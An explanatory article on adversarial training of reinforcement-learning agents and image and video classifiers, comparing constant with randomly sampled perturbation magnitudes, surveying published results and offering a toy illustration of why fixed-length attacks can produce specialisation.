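# Constant and randomly sampled perturbation magnitudes in adversarial training

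## What is being compared when attack strength is constant or sampled?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning system harder to fool. During training, an attack program disturbs the system's inputs in ways chosen to cause errors, and the system must learn to perform well anyway. Researchers first developed such attacks against image classifiers and later applied them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a game character, a car or a robot.

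Adversarial training requires choosing how large the disturbances are. The simplest option is to use one size throughout training, but the size can also be drawn at random so that the system meets both weak and strong attacks. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tried both on a simulated running robot. They reported that training at one size gave robustness near that size but not at much smaller or larger ones, while random sizes gave robustness over a wider range. Judging how general that result is first requires knowing exactly what "size" means and what each kind of training is meant to maximise.

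### The robot and the attack

The robot is HalfCheetah, a standard test problem distributed with the software library Gymnasium. The library's documentation page, *Half Cheetah*, describes it as a two-dimensional figure with nine body parts and eight joints. Every 0.05 simulated seconds, the learning program, or agent, receives an observation, x, made up of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the body, six joint angles, and nine velocities. The agent responds with an action, which consists of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each thigh, shin and foot. The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions.

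The reward at each step is the robot's forward speed in metres per second minus a tenth of the sum of the squared torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls over, and the return is the total reward over the episode. A robot that maintains 5 m/s therefore gets a return between 4,400 and 5,000, depending on how much torque it uses.

An observation attack falsifies the 17 numbers the policy receives but leaves the robot's true position and speed alone. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a noisy GPS reading, which does not move the car. The attack does harm by changing the policy's action. If the false observation puts the back thigh further forward than it is, the policy applies the wrong torque and the robot moves into a worse position than it should have. The attack then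 falsifies the observation of that position too.

Schott and colleagues split the disturbance into two parts:

x′ = x + ηA

Here x′ is what the policy receives, and A is the direction of the perturbation, a unit vector with 17 components. The perturbation magnitude η is the distance moved in that direction. Papers on classifiers usually write ε for the same quantity.

### What a magnitude of 0.15 means

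An attack's magnitude is meaningful only when the norm used to measure it is specified. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as with ordinary distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ attack of magnitude 0.15 can move all 17 observations by 0.15 at once. That disturbance has an ℓ2 length of 0.15 × √17, or about 0.62, which is about four times the length of an ℓ2 attack of magnitude 0.15. Spread evenly over the 17 observations, the ℓ2 attack moves each by only 0.036.

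*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the first study of attacks on already trained policies, corrected for this. Its agents played Atari games from four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. To match an ℓ∞ magnitude of ε, the study set the length of the ℓ2 attack to ε√28,224, or 168ε, and the length of the ℓ1 attack, which is the sum of all the absolute changes, to 28,224ε. Even after this correction, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage at equal ε, because it could concentrate its whole perturbation on a few pixels. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one.

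The units of a perturbation affect its size as much as the norm does. HalfCheetah's observations mix metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. An attack that applies a raw magnitude of 0.15 to one joint angle changes the reading by 8.6 degrees, while the same magnitude applied to forward speed changes it by 15 centimetres per second. Many researchers therefore normalise the observations first, rescaling each by how much it typically varies. If a joint's angular velocity has a standard deviation of 10 radians per second, a normalised change of 0.15 is a raw change of 1.5 radians per second.

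Attack radii from different papers can't be compared directly, because the papers differ in the norm they use and in whether they normalise observations first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, apply the ℓ∞ norm to normalised observations in their simulated-robot experiments. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library, also uses normalised observations and sets the radius at 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies its limit to observations before normalisation and notes that limits are then specific to each environment. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) attacks HalfCheetah at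 0.15. Schott and colleagues also test HalfCheetah at 0.15, but in the ℓ2 norm, and their published settings list no normalisation.

### Where the direction comes from

Most attacks on neural networks use a gradient to choose the direction of the perturbation. The gradient of a quantity with respect to the observation is a list of 17 slopes, one for each number in the observation, giving how fast the quantity changes as that number changes. Schott and colleagues' main attack uses the agent's critic, a second network that estimates the expected return after a given action.

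1. The policy computes its action for the observation x.
2. The critic estimates the return that this action will bring.
3. The attack computes the gradient g of that estimate with respect to the policy's input, holding the critic's own copy of x constant.
4. It sets A = −g/‖g‖₂ and gives the policy x + ηA.

The critic's copy of the state stays constant because only the robot's action has changed, not its real situation. Zhang and colleagues (2020) made the same correction to an earlier attack, which had also let the gradient flow through the critic's copy, and found the corrected attack more successful. Over a short distance η, the critic's estimate falls by about η‖g‖₂, and no other unit direction makes it fall faster.

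This is a single-step attack, which computes the gradient once and moves the input once. For a given policy and observation, single-step attacks at 0.05 and 0.15 have the same direction and differ only in size. The calculation treats the network as linear around x, an approximation that gets less accurate as η grows. Multi-step attacks recompute the gradient at each step. The usual method, described in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), is to take a small step along the sign of the gradient, clip the result to within ε of the original input, and repeat.

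Perturbations can also come from a trained agent instead of a gradient. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second agent to choose the disturbance, with a reward equal to the negative of the victim's. On HalfCheetah, this learned attack made the robot run backwards, which produced a large negative return, whereas earlier strong attacks had made it stop moving.

### Fixed-length attacks and budget attacks

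Dividing the gradient by its own length means the disturbance always has magnitude exactly η. Schott and colleagues use two other attacks with this property. One follows a gradient towards a randomly chosen target action and the other picks a random direction without using a gradient, but both rescale the result to length η. Under these fixed-length attacks, at η = 0.15, the policy never receives an observation with a disturbance of 0.05 or an undisturbed one.

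A budget attack, the more common formal definition, may use any disturbance up to η. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's problem as finding the x′ that most changes the network's output subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. The learned adversary of 2021 is also a budget attack in practice, since the second agent may propose a disturbance of any size and the program reduces only those that exceed the limit.

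Published formulas do not always match the stated limit. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the constraint as "at most ε" but uses a single-step formula whose perturbation always has size ε. For a linear function, this does not weaken the attack, because the worst point is always on the boundary. For a neural network, the worst point may lie inside the boundary, and multi-step attacks can find such points. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Atari agents in 2020, they took K steps of size ε/K along the sign of the gradient. A pixel whose gradient kept its sign therefore changed by the full ε, while one whose gradient changed sign halfway returned to its original value.

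Random noise can also have a constant or varying length. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws each coordinate of its noise uniformly between −ε and ε, so the overall length varies from step to step even though ε is constant. The random attack of Schott and colleagues has the same length every time. A paper that reports training "at a constant ε" may therefore have trained its agent on noise of varying length, and readers have to check how the attack is defined to find out.

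### The two training objectives

Write J(π, η) for the expected return of policy π when the attack disturbs every observation at magnitude η. The attack responds to the policy, so as π learns, the directions change with it. Constant-magnitude training looks for the policy that does best at one chosen value η₀:

maximise J(π, η₀) over π

Sampled-magnitude training draws η from a probability distribution p(η) and looks for the policy with the best average:

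maximise E[J(π, η)] over π, with η drawn from p(η)

Schott and colleagues sampled attack magnitudes uniformly from 0 to a maximum η_B, so weak and strong attacks were equally likely. Constant-magnitude training is the special case in which the distribution of magnitudes, p, puts all its probability on η₀. They therefore compared two of many possible distributions, one with no spread and one with some.

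The average of J applies when η is drawn once per episode and then held fixed. If the program draws a new η at every step, each episode mixes strengths, and its expected return may not equal the average of the expected returns at each fixed strength. The two are equal if p puts all its probability on one value. The policy receives only x′, not the current η, so a single policy has to handle every strength that p can produce.

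Both objectives differ from preparing for the worst case within a budget, where the attacker picks the most harmful disturbance of any length up to η. Under that objective, a constant limit already allows weak disturbances, though a strong attacker won't necessarily use them.

### Robustness profiles and the two meanings of "specialised"

After training, the policy is fixed and the tester varies η. The curve of J(π, η) against the test magnitude is the agent's robustness profile. Its value at η = 0 is nominal performance, the return with no attack. Constant-magnitude training is meant to raise the profile at one point, while uniform sampling is meant to raise its average between 0 and η_B.

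A profile depends on both the agent and the attack. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues held the perturbation limit at 0.075 and varied the attack on one ordinary Hopper agent. Its average return was 3,168 with no attack, 2,915 under random noise, 1,799 under an attack based on the agent's own value network, and 779 under an attack guided by a critic they had trained separately. Two profiles are comparable only if the attack method, the norm and the scaling are the same.

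Researchers may mean either of two things when they call an agent "specialised", and the invented returns below illustrate the difference. Agents P and Q were trained at a constant magnitude of 0.15, and agent R was trained on sampled magnitudes.

| Test magnitude | P (constant) | Q (constant) | R (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,000 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| 0.15 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

P is specialised in the relative sense. It beats R at the magnitude it trained on and loses to R at 0.05, but its own performance still improves as the attack weakens, as it should. Q is specialised in the absolute sense because it does worse under a weak attack than under the stronger one it trained on. An engineer could accept P if attacks near 0.15 were the main concern. With Q, making the sensors more accurate would make performance worse. The constant-magnitude objective at 0.15 does not distinguish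 P from Q, because they score the same there and it gives no weight to other magnitudes.

Only the weaker side is informative for the absolute sense. Almost any agent does worse when attacks exceed those it trained on.

Whether the absolute kind can appear depends on the attack used for testing. A budget attack with a limit of 0.15 can use every disturbance that a limit of 0.05 allows, including no disturbance. If the attacker always finds the worst option, an agent's return at 0.15 can therefore never be higher than its return at 0.05, and a measured profile like Q's would mean only that the attacker had failed to find the worst disturbance. This does not hold for fixed-length attacks, because an attack of length exactly 0.15 cannot use a disturbance of length exactly 0.05.

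The statement that robustness "does not transfer" to weaker attacks would be true of both P and Q. A rival's higher score at a weak attack establishes the statement only in the relative sense, because the absolute sense requires a dip in the agent's own profile.

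## Do other experiments find the same specialisation?

Before the 2026 HalfCheetah comparison, several groups had tested neural networks at perturbation magnitudes other than those used in training, and their results conflict. Pong-playing agents trained at one magnitude resisted attacks at others. A study of image classifiers reported that classifiers trained at one magnitude did not resist attacks at others. A later study of classifiers found that the best protection against a given attack often came from training against a stronger one.

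### Pong agents retrained at one magnitude

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong from frames of 42 × 42 grey pixels. They used A3C, an algorithm that trains one policy on several copies of the game in parallel. Once the agent played at its best on unaltered frames, they continued its training while an attack altered every frame.

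Kos and Song used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack that moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that makes the agent's preferred action less likely. They retrained the agent at ε = 0.001 and, separately, at ε = 0.005. They then froze each version and tested it at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

They reported that the retrained agent also resisted perturbations "of much greater (or smaller) magnitude" than those in its retraining. This is evidence against specialisation in the absolute sense. FGSM is a fixed-length attack, so the agent retrained at 0.005 had not been exposed to perturbations of 0.001 before the test and could have performed worse on them.

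The evidence is thin, though. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and published them only as plotted curves. They tested only with FGSM and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. The magnitudes they tested were also small, about 0.3 to 2.6 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A Pong score cannot exceed 21, so two agents that win every point get the same score even if one would do much worse in a harder game.

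The experiment provides little evidence about specialisation in the relative sense, because it included no agent trained on sampled FGSM magnitudes. The closest comparison was an agent retrained on random noise, with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum of 0.05 or 0.1. With enough noise, that agent also gained some resistance to FGSM, although retraining on FGSM seemed to work better.

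Kos and Song also mapped which action the network chose as they moved a frame along the attack direction and along a random direction perpendicular to it. Before retraining, the map was a patchwork in which small changes to the frame flipped the action back and forth. Retraining seemed to break it into even more pieces. An agent with such a map could withstand perturbations at three tested magnitudes and still fail at a magnitude between them.

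In a later Pong experiment, an agent resisted a range of perturbation magnitudes without any adversarial training. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, attacked an ordinary A3C agent with ten-step attacks. It kept a perfect score of 21 at limits of 1/255 and 3/255 (0.004 and 0.012), but fell to −17.85 at 5/255. By contrast, Kos and Song's ordinary agent failed under FGSM at magnitudes of 0.005 or less. Oikarinen and colleagues suggested that their agent was resistant because its network had max-pooling layers, which absorb many small changes to the input, and because A3C's training is more random than that of the other algorithm they used. Some of the resilience in Pong may therefore come from the network and the game, regardless of the training magnitude.

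### Agents trained against every disturbance up to a limit

Oikarinen and colleagues mainly tested their own training method, RADIAL-RL, and did so at several strengths. For each observation during training, the method calculates lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs across all disturbances of size up to ε, without running any attacks. In Atari games, it penalises the network if the bounds for a clearly worse action overlap with those for the chosen one. For simulated robots, it trains on the worst case that the bounds allow.

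This method differs from constant-magnitude training with a fixed-length attack in three ways. The bounds cover weak disturbances as well as strong ones. The training loss is a weighted sum of this adversarial term and the ordinary loss on undisturbed observations, which has a weight of 0.8 for the main Atari agents and 0.5 for the robots. The value of ε rises from zero to its final value during training, so an agent "trained at 1/255" by this method has been trained at every strength from zero to 1/255.

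Such agents kept much of their performance well beyond the perturbation limit they trained on. In the Atari game RoadRunner, an agent trained with perturbations up to 1/255 scored 44,495 undisturbed, 44,445 at 1/255, 39,560 at 3/255 and 23,820 at 5/255. It used DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each possible action. In the maze-like game Fruitbot, the score of an agent trained up to the same limit fell only from 28.0 to 27.5 at 5/255, while an ordinary agent's score fell from 30.2 to 8.8.

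Agents trained with the same perturbation limit differed in how well they withstood larger perturbations. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested SA-DQN, a method from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper that penalises an agent if a perturbation within the limit could change its action. Both SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN were trained with perturbations of up to 1/255, and at that magnitude SA-DQN matched RADIAL-DQN, scoring 44,300 points in RoadRunner. At 5/255 it scored 3,350, about a seventh of RADIAL-DQN's score. A comparison of constant and sampled magnitudes is therefore convincing only if everything else about the training stays the same.

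HalfCheetah shows a clearer trade-off. Oikarinen and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with two trained up to an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15, all using PPO, a common algorithm for continuous control. The attack searches within its limit for the disturbance that changes the policy's action most. These are average returns over 50 episodes:

| Test limit | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO, trained up to 0.15 | RADIAL-PPO, trained up to 0.15 |
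|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,566 | 4,175 | 4,724 |
| 0.0375 | 5,518 | 4,169 | 4,630 |
| 0.075 | 5,179 | 4,179 | 4,480 |
| 0.15 | 1,484 | 4,173 | 4,009 |

If ordinary training is treated as constant-magnitude training at η = 0, which it amounts to, all three agents are specialised in the relative sense. The two robust agents outperform the ordinary agent by a wide margin at 0.15 but do worse than it at half that strength. Neither robust agent is specialised in the absolute sense, because SA-PPO's performance varies by only a few points across attack strengths and RADIAL-PPO's improves as the attack weakens.

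The trade-off did not appear on the other two robots, Hopper and Walker2d. On both, RADIAL-PPO trained up to 0.075 beat the ordinary agent at every test strength, including zero. Its undisturbed returns were 3,738 on Hopper and 5,252 on Walker2d, compared with the ordinary agent's 2,741 and 3,635. HalfCheetah may therefore be unusually likely to show specialisation. Oikarinen and colleagues remarked that an ordinary agent is naturally robust on HalfCheetah up to about 0.075.

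The limits in the table are in the ℓ∞ norm, so they are not directly comparable with the ℓ2 magnitudes of the 2026 study. The smallest limit, 0.0375, allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 0.155. If both studies had scaled the observations in the same way, Schott and colleagues' test at 0.15 would fall near the weakest attack in the table, which reduced the ordinary agent's return by less than 1%. This comparison is rough because the attacks differed and the scaling probably did too.

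A few scores rose as the attack limit grew. An A3C version of RADIAL scored 29,920 in RoadRunner at 3/255 and 31,545 at 5/255, a difference of about one standard error of either score. Oikarinen and colleagues attributed such rises to the attack's design, which was to change the agent's action whether or not the new action was worse. Because this was a budget attack, a real rise would suggest a weak attacker rather than absolute specialisation.

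### The ImageNet observation

The best-known claim that constant magnitudes produce specialisation comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper states that networks trained with a fixed ε "become robust only to that specific value of ε", and recommends drawing a random ε for each training image.

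They gave no numbers for the fixed-ε networks. Their tables and appendices compare attack methods, network sizes, activation functions and the share of attacked images in each batch, but never a fixed magnitude with a random one. Readers therefore can't tell how quickly accuracy fell as the magnitude moved away from the training value, or whether it fell for weaker attacks, stronger attacks or both.

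Kurakin and colleagues did publish results for training with random magnitudes between 0 and 16, measured in grey levels out of 255. Their attack takes a single step towards the class that the network considers least likely. These are the percentages of 50,000 test images that each network classified correctly:

| Network | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
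| Ordinary training | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Sampled magnitudes | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |

Sampled-magnitude training gave almost the same accuracy at all four attack strengths and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. A deeper network did slightly better, with 74.4% to 75.7% accuracy under attack. Similar accuracy across strengths is the hoped-for result of sampling, but the results don't include a model trained at a fixed magnitude, so we can't tell how much of the similarity came from sampling and how much from adversarial training in general.

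The profile also dips slightly at weaker magnitudes, with accuracy one point higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. With 50,000 images, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, so the choice of test images does not explain the difference. In another run, reported in the appendix, accuracy rose from 73.8% at ε = 2 to 76.1% at ε = 8. The ordinary network got worse over the same range, so the attack had not simply stopped working. This is a very small case of specialisation in the absolute sense, in a network trained on sampled magnitudes.

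Half the images in every training batch of 32 were clean. If the fixed-ε networks also trained on such batches, they saw two magnitudes, zero and ε. The claim about fixed ε, "only to that specific value", would then have to mean that these networks failed between zero and ε, above ε, or both.

The network trained on sampled magnitudes was hardly robust to multi-step attacks. When the attack took many small steps towards the least likely class, accuracy fell to 29.1% at ε = 2 and 1.5% at ε = 16, compared with 23.3% and 0.7% for an ordinary network. Under a single-step attack at ε = 16, its accuracy was 73.9%. Training on random magnitudes had made the network robust to a range of attack sizes, but this robustness did not extend to multi-step attacks. The network may have learned something particular to single-step attacks, and the same could be true of the fixed-ε networks.

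### Fixed budgets on video

*Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) includes the kind of table that the ImageNet study lacks. Kinfu and Vidal trained networks to recognise 101 human actions in short video clips from the UCF101 dataset. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack, for both training and testing.

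Besides a budget, PGD needs a step size. Kinfu and Vidal measured which step size raised an ordinary network's error most and found that it grew with the budget, at roughly 0.2(ε + 1). For a budget of 8, the most damaging step was therefore about 1.8. They always tested with the most damaging step but trained with several. The table gives the percentage of test clips classified correctly:

| Training budget | Training step | No attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
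|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 1.8 (most damaging) | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |

In the three rows where the step equals the budget, the networks trained at 4 and 8 were each the most accurate of the three at the strength they were trained on. The networks trained at 8 and 12 practically tied at ε = 12, and the one trained at 12 was the most accurate at 15. This is specialisation in the relative sense but not in the absolute sense, because accuracy falls in every row as the attack gets stronger.

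The test set has 3,783 clips. At ε = 8, the network trained at 8 recognised about 130 more clips than the one trained at 4, a difference well beyond chance. At ε = 4, the network trained at 4 beat the one trained at 8 by only about 23 clips, which could easily be chance. The clearest result is that training at 12 hurt performance at ε = 4, where that network recognised 24.8% of clips, about 15 percentage points less than the other two.

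Kinfu and Vidal drew two conclusions that seem to contradict each other. In the abstract, they recommend a training budget smaller than the test budget. In the body, they write that a network trained at a given budget "almost always" does best at that budget, and that a defender who knows the test budget should train with it. Their table supports the second conclusion. Among test budgets that match a training budget, a smaller training budget did better only at ε = 12, where the network trained at 8 beat the one trained at 12 by 0.1 points, or about four clips. At ε = 8, the smaller training budget lost by 3.4 points.

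The table does support a different claim, that training with a less damaging step size at the same budget produces a better network. With the budget held at 8, the most damaging of the three step sizes gave the lowest accuracy in almost every column, and only 28.8% on undisturbed clips. Kinfu and Vidal use "sub-optimal" for both a smaller budget and a less damaging step, which may be how the two claims became confused.

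The step size also affects how constant the magnitude really is. If PGD starts from the unperturbed clip and takes steps as large as its budget, ε, a pixel can change only by −ε, 0 or +ε. Each step moves it the full distance or, if the gradient reverses, back to where it started. The network is therefore trained on hardly any weak attacks, even though the budget allows them.

A network trained with a budget that rose from 0 to 12 outperformed every fixed-budget network in the table at all four attack strengths. Networks whose training budget matched the attack strength were the best only among those with fixed budgets.

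### Training above the test strength

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers at many more strengths and found a different pattern. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained one ResNet18 network at each whole-number budget from 1 to 12, in units of 1/255. They then attacked all of them with 20-step PGD at a range of strengths. The table gives part of their results, as percentages correct, with the best of the listed networks in bold:

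| Test strength | Trained at 2 | At 4 | At 6 | At 8 | At 10 | At 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.9 | **79.1** | 77.8 | 76.7 | 74.1 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 65.5 | 67.8 | **68.5** | 66.9 | 65.2 |
| 6 | 35.3 | 50.3 | 55.6 | 58.6 | **59.1** | 59.0 |
| 8 | 19.4 | 36.2 | 44.3 | 48.8 | 51.1 | **52.5** |
| 12 | 4.3 | 15.5 | 24.2 | 31.2 | 35.7 | **39.3** |

Against the weaker attacks, the best training strength was about twice the test strength, rather than equal to it. Training at 8 gave 68.5% against attacks of 4, three points more than training at 4. For test strengths of 8 and above, the network trained at 12 did best. This was the strongest training setting in the study, so the true optimum may be higher.

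The advantage was not always large, and the exact optimum is uncertain. For attacks of strength 6, Sridhar and colleagues give the best training strength as 11 in the main text, 9 in the appendix and 10 in the table of results. The disagreement matters little, because networks trained at strengths from 8 to 12, all above the test strength, scored between 58.6% and 59.1%, and the sampling error with 10,000 test images is about half a point.

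The networks still specialise in the relative sense. The network trained at strength 12 was the most accurate against strong attacks, but against attacks of strength 2 it was eight percentage points less accurate than the one trained at 4. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the gap was 11.5 points (71.2% versus 82.7%). No training strength gave the highest accuracy at every test strength. However, every network's accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, so none was specialised in the absolute sense.

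Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning" against adversarial attacks. Starting from the expected attack strength, a designer trains networks at increasing strengths until validation error starts to rise, and keeps the last one before the rise. On CIFAR-10 images with non-adversarial damage, such as noise and weather effects, the ResNet18 network trained at strength 2 had the highest average accuracy, 82.0%, compared with 69.4% for the one trained at 12 and 66.0% for an ordinary network. A designer who expects noisy sensors more often than attackers would choose a much weaker training strength.

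A theoretical result also favours training above the test strength. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a training method in which the attacker may shift the whole dataset. Only the average distance moved is limited, so the attacker may move some images further than others. A second allowance, γ, accounts for the difference between a finite training set and the population it came from by letting the attacker reweight the images.

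Their theorem compares two losses, where a lower loss means better performance. The first is the average loss on new data when an attacker may move each input by up to ε. The second is the training loss when the attacker has the larger budget ε + σ, for any positive σ. With a probability of at least

1 − e^(−nγ) (4/δ)^m

the first is no greater than the second. Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a radius that shrinks as σ shrinks, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible data. The extra budget σ makes the balls larger, so that fewer of them cover the data and the guarantee becomes stronger. Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness at ε on new data typically requires a training budget above ε, and they add that too large a budget may harm performance on undisturbed data.

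This is only an upper bound on the loss and does not prove that the larger budget trains a better network. It is also of little use at realistic sizes. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the study's setting of γ = 0.1 and an extra budget σ of 2/255, the probability is above zero only if m is less than about 800. The balls would have a radius of at most 2/255, and nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs differ from one another by much more than twice that, so covering the training images alone would take tens of thousands of balls.

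Liu and colleagues did not test the recommendation either, because they trained every network at 8/255 and lowered only the test budget. Under a 200-step attack, standard adversarial training gave 42.9% accuracy at 8/255, 54.1% at 6/255 and 65.8% at 4/255, while their own method gave 46.8%, 57.6% and 67.6%. These results confirm that networks trained at 8/255 do better against weaker attacks. Showing that 8/255 is a good training budget for resisting attacks of 4/255 would have required networks trained at other budgets, as in Sridhar and colleagues' study.

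### Which disagreements are real

The table below sorts the results by the attack used for testing and by the two senses of specialisation.

| Experiment | Test attack | Training strength | Test strengths | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song, Pong | Single-step, fixed length | 0.001 or 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Absolute: none reported. Relative: no sampled-FGSM rival |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, RoadRunner (RADIAL-DQN) | Ten-step, budget | Up to 1/255 | 0 to 5/255 | Neither |
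| Oikarinen and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Largest change in action, budget | Up to 0.15 | 0 to 0.15 | Relative, against an ordinary agent |
| Kurakin and colleagues, fixed ε | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Claimed without numbers; sense unclear |
| Kurakin and colleagues, sampled ε | Single-step, fixed length | Random, 0 to 16 | 2 to 16 | Nearly flat; absolute dip of one point at ε = 2 |
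| Kinfu and Vidal, video | Multi-step, budget | 4, 8 or 12 | 0 to 15 | Relative, with the best results near the training strength |
| Sridhar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20-step, budget | 1 to 12 | 1 to 12 | Relative, with the best results below the training strength |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 200-step, budget | 8 | 4, 6 and 8 | Absolute: none. Relative: only one training strength |

Most rows show no absolute specialisation, but this is weak evidence against it because five of the eight experiments used budget attacks, which can show a dip only if the attacker makes mistakes. Only two experiments certainly used fixed-length attacks. The Pong study reported no dip, and the sampled ImageNet training had a very small one.

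The Pong study and the classifier studies conflict partly because specialisation has two senses. Kos and Song asked whether an agent trained at one strength still resisted attacks at another. Kinfu and Vidal, like Sridhar and colleagues, could also ask whether a different training strength would have done better. Against attacks at strength 2 on CIFAR-10, the network trained at strength 8 scored 76.7%, far above the 18.2% of an ordinary network, but training at strength 4 gave 79.1%.

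The two classifier studies disagree about which training strength works best, probably because strong training reduced accuracy much more in one than in the other. On video, raising the training budget from 8 to 12 cut accuracy on undisturbed clips from 64.1% to 34.3%. With accuracy that low, the network did not benefit from training above the test strength. On CIFAR-10, the same increase lowered ResNet18's accuracy only from 84.6% to 83.5%. This explanation is untested, because the studies also differ in their networks, data and training steps.

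Kos and Song's report and Kurakin and colleagues' remark reach opposite conclusions about training at a constant magnitude, and the sorting does not settle the conflict. One possible reason for the disagreement is scale. Kos and Song's strongest attack was about 2.6 grey levels, whereas the ImageNet study used magnitudes of up to 16. A network might tolerate a change of two levels from its training magnitude and fail after a change of ten. Checking this would require accuracies for the fixed-ε networks, which have not been published.

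## Why can an agent trained at one strength fail under a weaker attack?

An agent trained against attacks of one fixed length, such as those in Schott and colleagues' HalfCheetah study, can fail under a weaker attack because its training never includes smaller disturbances. The disturbances up to 0.15 form a solid ball around the true observation, and a fixed-length attack at 0.15 reaches only the ball's surface. Weaker attacks and the undisturbed observation lie inside the ball, so an agent can do well on the surface and badly inside without being penalised in training. If the attack could instead use any disturbance up to its budget, a larger budget would include every disturbance that a smaller one allows, so the agent's worst-case return could not be lower under the smaller budget.

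### An illustration with two states

In an invented example, a state s is +1 or −1, equally often, and an agent must name it. An attack of magnitude η pushes the observation towards the opposite state, so the agent sees x = (1 − η)s. At η = 1.5, the agent sees −0.5 when the state is +1, and 0.5 when the state is −1. An agent trained only at this magnitude learns to answer with the opposite of the sign it sees and is always right. At η = 0, it sees the true state, reverses it and is always wrong.

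Now suppose training draws η uniformly between 0 and 1.5. An observation more than 0.5 from zero can come only from an attack weaker than 0.5, so its sign matches the true state. This happens a third of the time. Observations nearer zero are ambiguous. For example, an observation of 0.3 could be state +1 at η = 0.7 or state −1 at η = 1.3, and the two are equally likely. Any rule is right half the time on these observations, so the best possible average accuracy is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

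| Rule | η from 0 to 0.5 | η from 0.5 to 1 | η from 1 to 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverse the sign | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Never reverse it | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Reverse it only within 0.5 of zero | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |

Sampling makes constant reversal a bad rule, but an agent that never reverses the sign is always wrong at 1.5, where the specialised agent was always right. Uniform sampling also leaves never reversing tied with reversing only near zero, and reversing only near zero still fails at moderate strengths. Making weak attacks slightly more likely than strong ones would break the tie in favour of never reversing. Training on just two magnitudes, 0 and 1.5, would not help, because reversing only near zero is always right at both and fails between them.

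So far the attack has not depended on what the agent learned. Now suppose the attacker knows the agent's rule and can push in either direction, still by exactly 1.5. When the state is +1, the attacker can show the agent either −0.5 or 2.5. An agent that always reverses the sign loses every time, because the attacker shows it 2.5 and it answers −1.

A more elaborate rule defeats this attacker. The agent reverses the sign of observations of size 0.5 and keeps the sign of observations of size 2.5, so it is right whichever way the attacker pushes. Undisturbed observations have size 1, which never occurs in training. If the rule switches halfway between 0.5 and 2.5, the agent reverses these too and is again always wrong when there is no attack. An attacker that responds to the policy therefore makes the specialised rule harder to learn, but does not prevent the agent from learning it while the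 perturbation length is fixed. An attacker that can use any length up to 1.5 does prevent this, because it can move both states to an observation of 0, where no rule is right more than half the time.

### Recognising the attack

Something similar to the sign reversal happens in image classifiers when an attack's direction depends on the image's true label, as it normally does in the single-step attack FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. They argue that a single step changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network learns to recognise the change and infer the label from it.

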